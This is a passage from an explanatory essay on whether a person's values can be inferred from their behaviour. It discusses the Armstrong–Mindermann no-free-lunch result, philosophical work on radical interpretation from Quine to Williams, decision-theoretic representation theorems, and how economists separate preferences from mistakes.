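Armstrong agreed with Kokotajlo that the claim that the degenerate pairs are simple has much stronger formal support than the claim that the intended pair is complex. But he thought there was good reason to believe the second claim too. The intended pair determines both what a person does and how large a mistake they make in each situation, so a program for the pair must be about as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and the facts about bias.

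He compared this to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one, the second file should be larger unless the pictures are closely related.

Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what Armstrong was trying to prove. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the pictures are closely related, because the shortest program for the policy already includes the person's values and biases. Identifying the mistakes would then take only a few more instructions.

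Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that someone would need to show a simple way to derive the facts about bias from the policy. Nobody had found one, and he took that as evidence against the idea.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people could have failed to find a simple rule even if the hypothesis were true. In that case, finding a person's biases would require finding the shortest program for their policy, and no general method can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object. For the same reason, it would be very hard to show directly that the hypothesis is true.

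Armstrong also gave a formula for how much extra information an observer might need. Suppose n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that also generates the facts about bias. An observer who has the policy then needs about log₂(n) more bits to identify the program that generates both. That is about ten bits for a thousand candidates and a thousand bits for 2^1000 candidates.

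Armstrong doubted that excluding the bad explanations would be easier. He agreed that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but he expected other pairs, almost as degenerate, to take their place. Excluding those would take more information, and by the time the observer had excluded every bad pair, they would in effect have specified the right one by hand.

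Another commenter thought that we might learn about a person's planner as well as their values from ordinary evidence, since people say things like "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising instead of watching television." Armstrong replied that such a remark is still only something the person said, and that the observer needs a further assumption to decide whether it is true.

Simplicity does seem to help in everyday cases. Kokotajlo described someone who claims to care about the poor, but who gives little, gives conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. We could explain this by saying that the person cares about the poor but makes a series of mistakes, or that they want to look generous. If we choose the second explanation because it is simpler, we are using something like Occam's razor to infer what the person wants.

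But we have already narrowed the choice to two motives that we know people have. We left out the possibility that the person values only giving exactly what they give. A prior over all possible programs must include that explanation, and assign it a high probability if it is short.

### What if people don't have a reward function?

One commenter doubted that the intended pair could be the simplest way to generate the policy, because people probably don't work that way. The commenter expected that simple laws actually govern physics, but would have been astonished to learn that human behavior comes from trying to maximize a reward function in the head. If behavior doesn't arise that way, the shortest program for a person's policy might describe how the brain works without containing a planner or a reward function.

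Such a program could predict the person perfectly, but an assistant couldn't learn from it what to do for them. The simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy could still be degenerate. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction between describing people to predict them and describing them to find preferences we could satisfy. The simplest description, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, can be very different for the two purposes.

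Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor was not enough, but argued only that Armstrong and Mindermann had not shown this. He expected a better theory of the mind to divide it into many parts, none of them labeled as the planner or the reward function. People would then have to decide which parts an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. He thought that decision might depend on philosophical questions about what rationality is, which a search for short programs would not answer.

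## Can beliefs and desires be read off behavior at all?

Philosophers debated a version of this problem more than half a century before Armstrong and Mindermann published their proof. They asked whether a person's behavior, or even every physical fact about the person, determines what they mean, believe and want. Some concluded that several conflicting answers can be equally good. Others thought that a proper understanding of what beliefs and desires are would leave only one answer.

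### Quine's rabbit

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a case the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined in 1960, in which a translator meets a speaker of an entirely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "Gavagai." The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", works out the speaker's words for yes and no, and tests the guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another color and no to an owl.

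The speaker's answers fit both "Lo, a rabbit" and "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear. The translator could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes suggests that the word means a whole rabbit only if the translator has correctly guessed which words mean "is the same as". If those words really mean "is part of the same rabbit as", someone talking about rabbit parts would say yes too. As with the student's late paper, a different guess about one unknown can make up for a different guess about the other.

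Quine thought a speaker's whole view of the world could be translated in more than one acceptable way, so that the same sentence came out true in one translation and false in another. He took this to show that there is no fact about which translation is right, not that translators lack evidence.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence always leaves room for more than one theory, in physics as well as in translation, yet nobody concludes that there are no physical facts. Quine answered that translation has a further problem. Even after we choose one complete theory of nature, and so settle every physical fact, conflicting translations still fit. Since Quine held that the physical facts fix all the facts, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

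This answer depends on which physical facts bear on meaning. Quine counted only a speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only if these dispositions are the only facts about translation, which is what Quine had to show. Someone who thinks the workings of the brain also matter can accept that behavior doesn't settle translation without accepting that nothing does. Other critics pointed out that Quine's conclusion also applies to our own words. If it is right, there is no fact about what I mean by "rabbit", even though I seem to know what I mean in a way that no observer does.

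Quine never claimed that translation is impossible in practice. Translators choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, and they doubt a translation that has the speaker saying one silly thing after another. Philosophers call this policy the *principle of charity*. Neil Wilson introduced the name in 1959 for a rule that Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, distinguishes from the better-known versions. Quine thought charity was good practical advice but could not show which translation was correct.

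### Davidson's two unknowns

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, gave charity a larger role. His interpreter also starts with no knowledge of the speaker, but has to work out the speaker's beliefs as well as the meanings of their words. The evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. For example, a German speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other, but they begin with neither. The interpreter's problem has the same form as p(R) = π, where an observer sees one result of two unknown causes.

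Davidson's interpreter begins with charity, provisionally assuming that the speaker is largely rational and believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same place. The interpreter therefore assumes that a speaker standing in the rain believes it is raining, so "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining. The interpreter then checks this against other sentences that contain the same words, and revises the meanings and beliefs together until the whole account makes the speaker intelligible. Any successful interpreter must find that the speaker's beliefs are "largely true and largely like their own" (Lepore, 1998, *Conceptual schemes*).

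Charity still leaves some choices open. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can take "blue" to mean green, which makes their statement true, or to mean blue, which gives them a false belief about emeralds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson thought either choice acceptable, provided the interpreter sticks to it. He compared the two interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Unlike Quine, he did not think this showed that there are no facts about meaning.

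The comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius suits another of Davidson's examples better. We could take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence about Rome stays true or false as before, just as switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change whether a room is too cold. But the emerald interpretations differ on whether the speaker has made a mistake, so only a friend who accepts the second should tell the speaker that emeralds are green.

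Charity also makes mistakes hard to find, because interpreters who follow it avoid attributing them. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, noted that common versions of the principle seem to undermine otherwise perfectly good social science accounts that describe people as irrational. Part of Henderson's solution was to treat charity as preparatory. Interpreters need it for a rough first translation, but they are free to find irrationality later.

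### Lewis and Karl

The philosopher David Lewis gives the interpreter far more evidence in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what he is made of, his entire physical history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. This covers everything in Christiano's lookup table, as well as the machinery that produces it. From these facts, we have to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis meant this as a way to ask how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, not as a practical method.

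Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation. Four mostly concern language: Karl generally tries to speak truthfully, a reasonably simple set of rules gives his sentences their meanings, his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and those beliefs stay the same whether we state them in his language or ours. The two that bear most directly on values are the *Principle of Charity* and the *Rationalization Principle*.

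In Lewis's version of charity, Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by our standards. Lewis preferred to allow for differences in Karl's life rather than take the cruder approach of giving him our own beliefs and desires. A shared way of reasoning should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. A shared set of basic values should also yield both our desires and Karl's, once we account for the different beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing also matters, for example in whether Karl learned to like raw eel. This version of charity allows Karl the mistakes we would have made in his position. Richard Grandy had recently defended a similar rule, the principle of humanity, as a rival to simple charity.

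The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions should have the highest expected utility of any action available to him at the time. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is.

These two principles exclude all three of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. Rationalization excludes the reversed pair. It allows the greedy and indifferent pairs, but Charity excludes those, because in Karl's place we would want something, and not just to do whatever we already do. Charity also applies to beliefs. If Karl hated cake but thought the slice was salad, taking it would be perfectly rational. Charity excludes this explanation because Karl's eyes work and he is looking at a cake.

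Armstrong and Mindermann would count these principles as extra assumptions about the planner. Lewis thought that they come from the common-sense theory that gives "belief" and "desire" their meanings, so nothing counts as Karl's desires unless it roughly fits the principles. On this view, someone who says that Karl hates cake and always pursues what he hates isn't talking about desires. The theory also includes an empirical claim that almost every human being has some system of beliefs and desires that fits. Lewis's view gives a good reason to dismiss the degenerate pairs, regardless of how many bits they take to write down.

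It is less helpful with ordinary mistakes. Lewis accepted that there may be no interpretation that fits every constraint perfectly, and that different compromises may then be equally good. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires. People who make mistakes will often be such cases, because anyone who fails to maximize expected utility violates the Rationalization Principle. We can say that the thief wants the goods and reasons well, or that the thief wants to stop and can't. Each account fits some constraint that the other doesn't. The same is true of the dieter who takes the cake.

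Lewis was much less willing to accept that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still differ on what Karl wants. If you prove that this is possible, he wrote, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints." He called this a credo, and the label is accurate because he would respond to any counterexample by looking for another constraint.

Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) now thought that we should interpret Karl's kind, usually human beings in general, before interpreting Karl. He compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number in a register. If one calculator is defective, that state may not have its usual effects, but we still say that the number is in the register because that is what the state means in calculators of that model. Similarly,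 Karl may want fame even if the wish never affects him in the normal way, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people.

This gives an interpreter a way to recognize rare faults. It is less useful for faults that most people share, such as the planning fallacy, because there is no majority without the fault to compare them with. Lewis also conceded that several interpretations of a kind might tie for best. He said Karl's attitudes are then indeterminate wherever the tied interpretations conflict.

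### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett approached beliefs and desires through prediction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we predict what something will do in three ways. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature, as we do for a pot on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume the thing will do what it was made to do, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them. The intentional stance is usually the only practical way to predict what a person or a good chess computer will do.

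For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being something whose behavior we can usefully predict by assuming it has them. In an early passage that appears in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he recommends deciding whether a computer qualifies "without reference to whether the object really has beliefs." Critics took this to mean that beliefs are useful fictions.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that beliefs are as real as centers of gravity. Taking a chair apart won't reveal its center of gravity, but the chair tips over when that point is no longer above its base. Dennett's general test is that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every point, even if the description contains some errors. For example, if we say that a woman wants to catch the 8:15 train, we can predict where she will be for the next half hour.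 Without referring to that desire, we would need an enormous physical description to predict this equally well.

The test resembles the simplicity measures of the last section, but because Dennett allows errors, more than one description can pass it. One observer may describe someone's behavior with a few simple desires and accept many wrong predictions, while another may use a longer list of desires and make fewer wrong predictions. Dennett thought both could be describing real patterns, and that the choice between them would depend on what each observer needed.

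Two sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person's behavior equally well, with no other evidence favoring either. Dennett denied that one of them must then be the truth about the person. He granted that one interpretation sometimes turns out much better in the end, but added, "don't count on it." He also thought exact ties between complete interpretations would be very rare.

Dennett could exclude the reversed pair, which anyone can produce by adding two minus signs and which seems to tie exactly with the original, because the intentional stance assumes that the agent is rational. He should worry instead about ties between accounts that both make good sense of a person. At a single lunch, for example, someone who eats cake could be a cake lover or a weak-willed dieter. We can usually tell such accounts apart as we learn more about the person's life. If nothing we could learn would distinguish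 them, Dennett would say that there was no further fact about which was right, and a friend who wanted to help would have to decide what to do without one.

### Can choices measure belief and desire?

Some theorems in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, seem to show that choices alone reveal both what a person believes and what they want. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first of these *representation theorems* in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Davidson acknowledged Ramsey's influence on work he did with Patrick Suppes in the 1950s.

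Ramsey's method works in steps. Suppose a woman prefers cake to salad, and we set cake at 1 and salad at 0.

1. We offer her cake if a coin lands heads and salad if it lands tails, or the reverse. If she doesn't mind which, she must think that heads and tails are equally likely.
2. We look for a meal that she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between cake and salad. If it is soup, then soup is worth 0.5 to her. If she likes a sandwich exactly as much as a coin toss between cake and soup, then a sandwich is worth 0.75.
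3. We offer her cake if the Broncos win their next football game and salad if they lose. If she likes this bet exactly as much as a sandwich, she must think the Broncos have a 75% chance of winning.

The general result is that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, one probability function P and one utility function u reproduce all of them through the rule

value of an option = Σ P(s) · u(result of the option in s), summed over all the ways s that things could turn out

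The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. One of the axioms, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers cake to soup and soup to salad also prefer cake to salad.

But P and u are unique only if we assume this choice rule and require beliefs to be probabilities. Lyle Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give a formula that turns any probability p below 1 into such a degree of belief b:

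b = 1/(1 − p) − 2

For the woman who bets on the Broncos, p is 0.75, so b is 2. Her belief that they will lose goes from 0.25 to about −0.67. If we assume that she turns each b back into a weight of 1 − 1/(b + 2) before adding up the utilities, we predict exactly the same choices.

The standard theorems also assume that a meal is worth the same to her whoever wins. Suppose instead that the difference between any two meals matters three times as much to her after a Broncos win as after a loss. Then she could think the Broncos have an even chance of winning and still choose as she does.

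| Account of the woman | Belief in a Broncos win | Cake's advantage over salad | Choice rule | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Probability 0.75 | 1 either way | Weight utilities by probability | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Different scale for belief | Strength 2 | 1 either way | Weight utilities by 1 − 1/(b + 2) | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Different desires | Probability 0.5 | 1.5 after a win, 0.5 after a loss | Weight utilities by probability | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |

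The account with a different scale for belief may be just another way of writing the standard one, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the account with different desires can't be, because the two differ on whether the woman is making a mistake. If the Broncos' chances are in fact even, then on the standard account she is overconfident and should stop giving up sandwiches for this bet, while on the account with different desires she is right about the Broncos and has nothing to correct.

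Zynda proposed that only what all the representations share is real. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks a win is more likely than a loss, but not that they think it is much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this discards too much. If we had to stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, we would choose at once. We would hesitate longer between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, and the natural explanation is that we think those two possibilities are about equally likely. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* looks for a principled way to tell whether two representations describe different minds or the same mind in different terms.

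Meacham and Weisberg also doubt that choices alone could reveal what is in someone's mind. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he keeps choosing to protect her. A representation theorem would still attribute his old beliefs and desires to him.

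Lewis could answer that the story makes no sense, because Holmes's desires are whatever best explains what he does. Meacham and Weisberg would count that as an extra assumption, and they have reason to doubt it, because beliefs and desires are connected to fear, anger, memory and perception as well as to choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. If Holmes felt disappointed every time Adler escaped harm, that would be evidence about what he wanted, even though the disappointment never affected his choices.

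The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that we should still accept the standard account as the best explanation of someone's preferences. This would be more convincing if people obeyed the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could keep the theory by saying that these shoppers particularly enjoy saving a fifth of the price. But if we adjust utilities whenever a choice looks like a mistake, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out", and nobody can fail to maximize it. The greedy pair has the same defect, and so does the strictest form of revealed preference, the economists' practice of treating what a person chooses as what the person prefers.

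### Do naturalness and rationality leave one answer?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1977 that extra constraints could never fix what our words refer to, because any new constraint is just more sentences that someone can reinterpret. Lewis replied that some properties are more *natural* than others, regardless of how we describe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "grue", Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green until some future date and blue things afterwards. Everything anyone has ever said about green emeralds fits the theory that "green" means grue. Lewis held that "green" means green because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, and that "gavagai" means rabbit for the same kind of reason.

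Naturalness would also count against interpreting someone as valuing cake until next Tuesday and salad after that. But it doesn't distinguish loving cake from hating it, since both attitudes are about the same ordinary food.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), Robert Williams defends a version of Lewis's theory that relies mainly on rationality. He starts with perception and bodily movement, whose content he explains by their biological functions, much as a thermostat's sensor represents the temperature of a room. The correct account of the beliefs and desires in between is then the one that makes the person most rational. To define "most rational", Williams needs facts about when evidence justifies a belief, and when beliefs and desires justify an action. He adds these to the physical facts as a new basic ingredient. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion when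 they compared their result to Hume's argument about *is* and *ought*.

Williams uses rationality to explain why naturalness matters. He considers a "twisted" interpretation of a woman called Sally, which gives all her concepts the wrong meanings in such a way that the errors cancel out, as in the example about Rome. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. The ordinary interpretation gives her a sensible explanation of what she has seen, while the twisted one makes her less rational because it has her appeal to bizarre properties that explain nothing.

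The philosopher Imogen Dickie objected that this works only in a cooperative world. If a demon with a tennis racket is secretly hitting the balls wherever it likes, redness explains nothing either, so the ordinary interpretation seems to lose its advantage. Williams (2021) answers in *Reply to Critics* that Sally's conclusion is false but still justified, because it best explains her evidence. To defend this, he has to say that redness is the right kind of property to use in explanations even in a world where it explains nothing, and he admits that the dispute depends on whether he is right about this.

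In the same reply, Williams imagines a creature that has all of Sally's experiences and behaves as she does, but works internally by a huge lookup table. He denies that it shares her beliefs and desires, and calls it "as dumb as a toaster." His critic Adam Pautz thinks that what someone believes depends only on conscious experience, behavior and other facts near the surface, though he might not accept that the creature matches Sally in those respects. The creature would seem to count as a believer on Dennett's definition, since we could predict it as easily as we predict Sally. If Williams is right, Christiano's table of everything a person would do might leave out something that determines what the person wants. David Chalmers has raised similar questions about AI systems.

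Even if we choose the interpretation that makes a person most rational, we can still find mistakes, provided we consider their whole life. Suppose a man eats cake at one lunch in ten, avoids the bakery on his way home, buys scales, and complains about every slice he eats. If each slice is a rational choice by someone who loves cake, the scales, detours and complaints make no sense. We make him more rational overall by accepting that he sometimes gives in to temptation. This works because the lapses conflict with so much else he does. If someone makes the same mistake all the time and has arranged their life around it, the interpretation that makes them most rational may treat the mistake as something they want.

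## How do economists tell a preference from a mistake?

Economists advise governments on whether a tax or a pension rule will make people better off, so they need a way to find out what people want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed relying on observable purchases instead of feelings, which nobody could measure. This approach became known as revealed preference.

### Which choices fit a utility function?

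Revealed preference theory includes a test that people's choices can fail. Suppose two diners, Ann and Beth, each choose from every menu we can make from three dishes.

| Menu | Ann takes | Beth takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, salad, soup | Cake | Cake |
| Cake, salad | Cake | Cake |
| Cake, soup | Cake | Soup |
| Salad, soup | Salad | Salad |

Ann's choices fit a utility function that gives cake 3, salad 2 and soup 1, but no utility function fits Beth's. She takes cake when all three dishes are available, so cake would need a higher number than soup, but she takes soup when the only other dish is cake. This breaks the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. In its simplest form, the axiom requires that anyone who takes one option when a second is available never takes the second when the first is available. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) explain in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*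 that if we observe a single choice from every menu, a utility function fits the choices if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

Beth may still be choosing systematically. Rubinstein and Salant describe people who first discard any option that another clearly beats, then choose by taste among the rest. Suppose Beth discards a dish whenever another is both cheaper and more filling, and salad beats soup on both counts. She then never considers soup when salad is on the menu, although she likes soup better than cake.

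Economists rarely see choices from every menu, but they often have records of what people bought at different prices. Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and a shopper spends $7 on three apples and an orange. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $7 on one apple and three oranges. Each week the other basket would have cost only $5, so the shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function in which more is always better than less exactly when the record contains no contradiction like this one, either between two baskets or around a longer chain.

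Passing such a test shows only that someone acts as if they were maximizing something. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who always does what satisfies their desires least, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. This person's choices would pass. People can also pass without pursuing a goal. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) cites a proof that anyone who chooses by working through a checklist satisfies the weak axiom.

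### Why assuming rationality isn't enough

Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming that people choose what is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, pointed out that even if people are perfectly rational, an observer can't infer from their choices which situations make them better off, because they may care about what they could have chosen as well as what they get.

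Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, turned this into a theorem. Let h(x | X) be how happy a person is after choosing option x from menu X. A rational person takes the option with the highest h on the menu, and H(X) is the happiness that results. The theorem is that for any record of choices and any menu Z, there is a function h that makes every choice rational and also makes Z the best menu of all:

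H(Z) > H(Y) for every other menu Y

Kőszegi and Rabin call the theorem trivial, and we can prove it with the reward function from the greedy pair. Let h be 1 for whatever the person takes from each menu and 0 for everything else, then add 2 to every option on Z. The person makes the same choices, because adding 2 to everything on a menu doesn't change which option is best. But H is now 3 for Z and 1 for every other menu.

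Their most extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if death were the only option. Common sense rules that out. Bernheim gives a formula that covers more believable cases:

well-being = f(option taken) − α × [highest g on the menu − g(option taken)]

Here g measures how virtuous an option is, f measures how pleasant it is, and α is the strength of the guilt people feel when they don't choose the most virtuous option. Suppose a woman can split $10 equally with a partner or keep it all. Let f be the dollars she keeps, g be 1 if she splits the money and 0 if she keeps it all, and α be 100.

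- If she splits the money, her well-being is 5 − 0 = 5.
- If she keeps it all, her well-being is 10 − 100 = −90.
- If somebody else gives her the whole $10 and she has no say, her well-being is 10 − 0 = 10.

She will always split the money, although she would be happiest if she had no choice. Asking whether she wants somebody else to decide in her favor wouldn't reveal this, because agreeing would make her responsible and bring back the guilt. With guilt this strong, her choices depend entirely on g, while her resulting well-being depends entirely on f.

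The same difficulty affects real experiments. Kőszegi and Rabin report that most subjects would rather get $11 while a stranger gets $25 than get $10 each, which suggests that people don't mind getting less than someone else. But in a survey by Loewenstein and colleagues, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement that gave the other side more, even when their own share stayed the same. Both findings could be right if people are envious but would feel even worse about hurting someone.

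Economists have traditionally avoided the problem by assuming that a person's happiness with an option doesn't depend on what else was on the menu. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often a good approximation. But we can't confirm it from choices, and in many experiments some people, like Beth, choose differently when the menu changes. To treat such people as perfectly rational, we have to let their happiness depend on the menu, and then the theorem applies.

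### Learning about mistakes from bets

Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that economists keep learning from choices but replace the assumption of perfect rationality with more believable ones, since every conclusion about welfare needs assumptions that choices can't test. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) sets out the method. The observer finds bets where it is obvious what the person wants, uses them to work out what the person believes, and compares those beliefs with the facts. If the beliefs are wrong, the observer looks for a general account of the error and uses it to interpret choices where the person's wishes are less obvious.

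In their main example, a woman has seen a fair coin land heads three times in a row and can choose between two bets on the next flip. One pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, an average of $105. The other pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, an average of $102.50. She takes the second. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, but if she hasn't seen any flips, she chooses the better bet.

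If we assume that she wants as much money as possible, however the coin lands, she must think after three heads that tails is more likely than heads. (If she cares only about her average winnings, she must put the chance of tails above 53.8%.) The belief that tails is due after a run of heads is called the gambler's fallacy.

Now we offer her fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. After three tails, she again gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is due. When no run of flips misleads her, she prefers the bets with five pieces. We can conclude that she likes oranges more than apples. If she thinks tails has a 60% chance after three heads, and she values each extra piece of either fruit as much as the last, an orange must be worth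 more than three and a half apples to her.

An assistant who knew this would give her an orange and talk her out of the bad bets. In terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer has found both the planner and the reward function. An economist who insisted that she was rational could say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, but then we could learn nothing from the fruit bets about which fruit she likes.

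Kőszegi and Rabin accept that no evidence about a gambler's choices or welfare could refute an economist who says she has a taste for betting on tails. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because it also predicts what she will do in new situations, while the taste has to be adjusted afterwards to fit each one. Their argument is persuasive for coins, because almost nobody thinks she has such a taste. It is weaker when both explanations are believable. Their example is a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anesthetic, then asks for one during labor. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case an assistant should respect her request. Or she may have understood the pain and lost her self-control, in which case the assistant should hold her to the plan. She clearly mispredicted her own behavior, but we can't tell from that which of her two choices was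 the mistake.

A similar question arises about Boltzmann rationality. If a man choosing between options worth 2 and 1 takes the better one about 73% of the time, his other choices could be errors or changes of taste. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, observes that we can tell which by letting him choose between menus.

- If he makes errors, having both options is worth 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73 to him. He should want us to remove the worse one, which would leave him with 2.
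- If his tastes vary, he gets whichever option he likes better that day, and having both is worth log(e² + e¹), or about 2.31. He should want to keep both.

Ke proves that choices at both stages identify a person's utility function, given several axioms. One axiom requires people to know how often they will make mistakes. The student with the late paper would violate this axiom by expecting to finish on time.

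### How this compares with the no-free-lunch result

Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem, published a decade before Armstrong and Mindermann's work, is narrower in one respect because it assumes a perfectly rational planner. Under that assumption, choices still reveal which dish a person prefers on a particular menu, but not which menu is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann also let the planner vary, so choices don't reveal even the preferred dish. They also examined formally whether simplicity could replace the missing assumption, while Kőszegi and Rabin use it only informally, when they call the gambler's fallacy the more parsimonious explanation.

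But the economists' theorem shows that fixing the planner may not be enough. Amin and Singh's method of inferring an optimal agent's rewards from new environments assumes that a state is worth the same to the agent whatever else was available. If the agent also cares about what it could have had, each new environment is a new menu in which the same state can have a different value, so observing more environments may not help. However, Kőszegi and Rabin also use a worked example to show how preferences and mistakes can be inferred together under a few stated assumptions. Economists who estimate models of how people choose over time rely on similar assumptions.

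### Ranking only what people choose consistently

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines welfare by people's choices themselves, rather than by preferences behind those choices. In its ranking, x is above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any choice situation that counts. A choice situation includes the menu and conditions such as the time of day, the order of the options, or which option is the default.

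Suppose an office worker chooses among an apple, a candy bar and a cracker. After lunch she likes the apple best, then the candy bar. Late in the afternoon she likes the candy bar best, then the apple. Both times she likes the cracker least. At one counter the crackers are at the front, and she takes one without looking at anything else.

| Situations that count | Apple or candy? | Apple or cracker? | Candy or cracker? |
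|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch | Apple | Apple | Candy |
| After lunch and late afternoon | No ranking | Apple | Candy |
| After lunch, late afternoon and the counter | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

Each new situation we observe can add a conflict between choices but can't remove one, so observing more can leave us able to conclude less. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity. They prove that when people's choices are only slightly inconsistent, the ranking stays close to the one standard economics would give.

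They also prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, however inconsistent the person is. If apple ranked above candy, candy above cracker, and cracker above apple, the worker could never take anything from a menu with all three. So there can't be a circle as long as that menu counts and she always takes something.

We can recover a more useful ranking by excluding some situations. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding those in which a person misunderstands the options, for example because they weren't paying attention, forgot something, or predicted the results wrongly. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, while the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel call the excluded situations *suspect*, and define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation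 that conflicts with choices in situations that aren't suspect.

If we exclude the counter with the crackers, we can again rank the apple and the candy above the cracker. But to rank the apple against the candy, we must also exclude either the afternoon choices or the ones after lunch, and the ranking depends on which we exclude. Bernheim and Rangel give arguments for both sides in cases like this. When people choose well in advance, temptation may influence them less, but they may also underestimate how much they will enjoy the reward. Letting the worker decide which of her choices should count doesn't solve the problem, because she would have to make that decision at a particular time too.

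Bernheim and Rangel want economists to use evidence other than choices, such as brain scans or tests of what the person knew, to decide which choices are suspect. This makes the judgment easier to check, but someone still has to decide which failures of attention or prediction disqualify a choice, and that decision is an assumption about the planner.

The method also has trouble with mistakes that people make every time. If the student always starts papers too late, the method ranks starting late above starting early. We could exclude those choices because the student misjudges how long writing will take, but that would leave no choices about when to start. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, we could use the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound. Such people may be hard to find for the planning fallacy.

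### Is there a rational person underneath?

Many behavioral economists are more confident that they can recover people's true preferences. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes all the errors, but doesn't explain how that agent is supposed to think.

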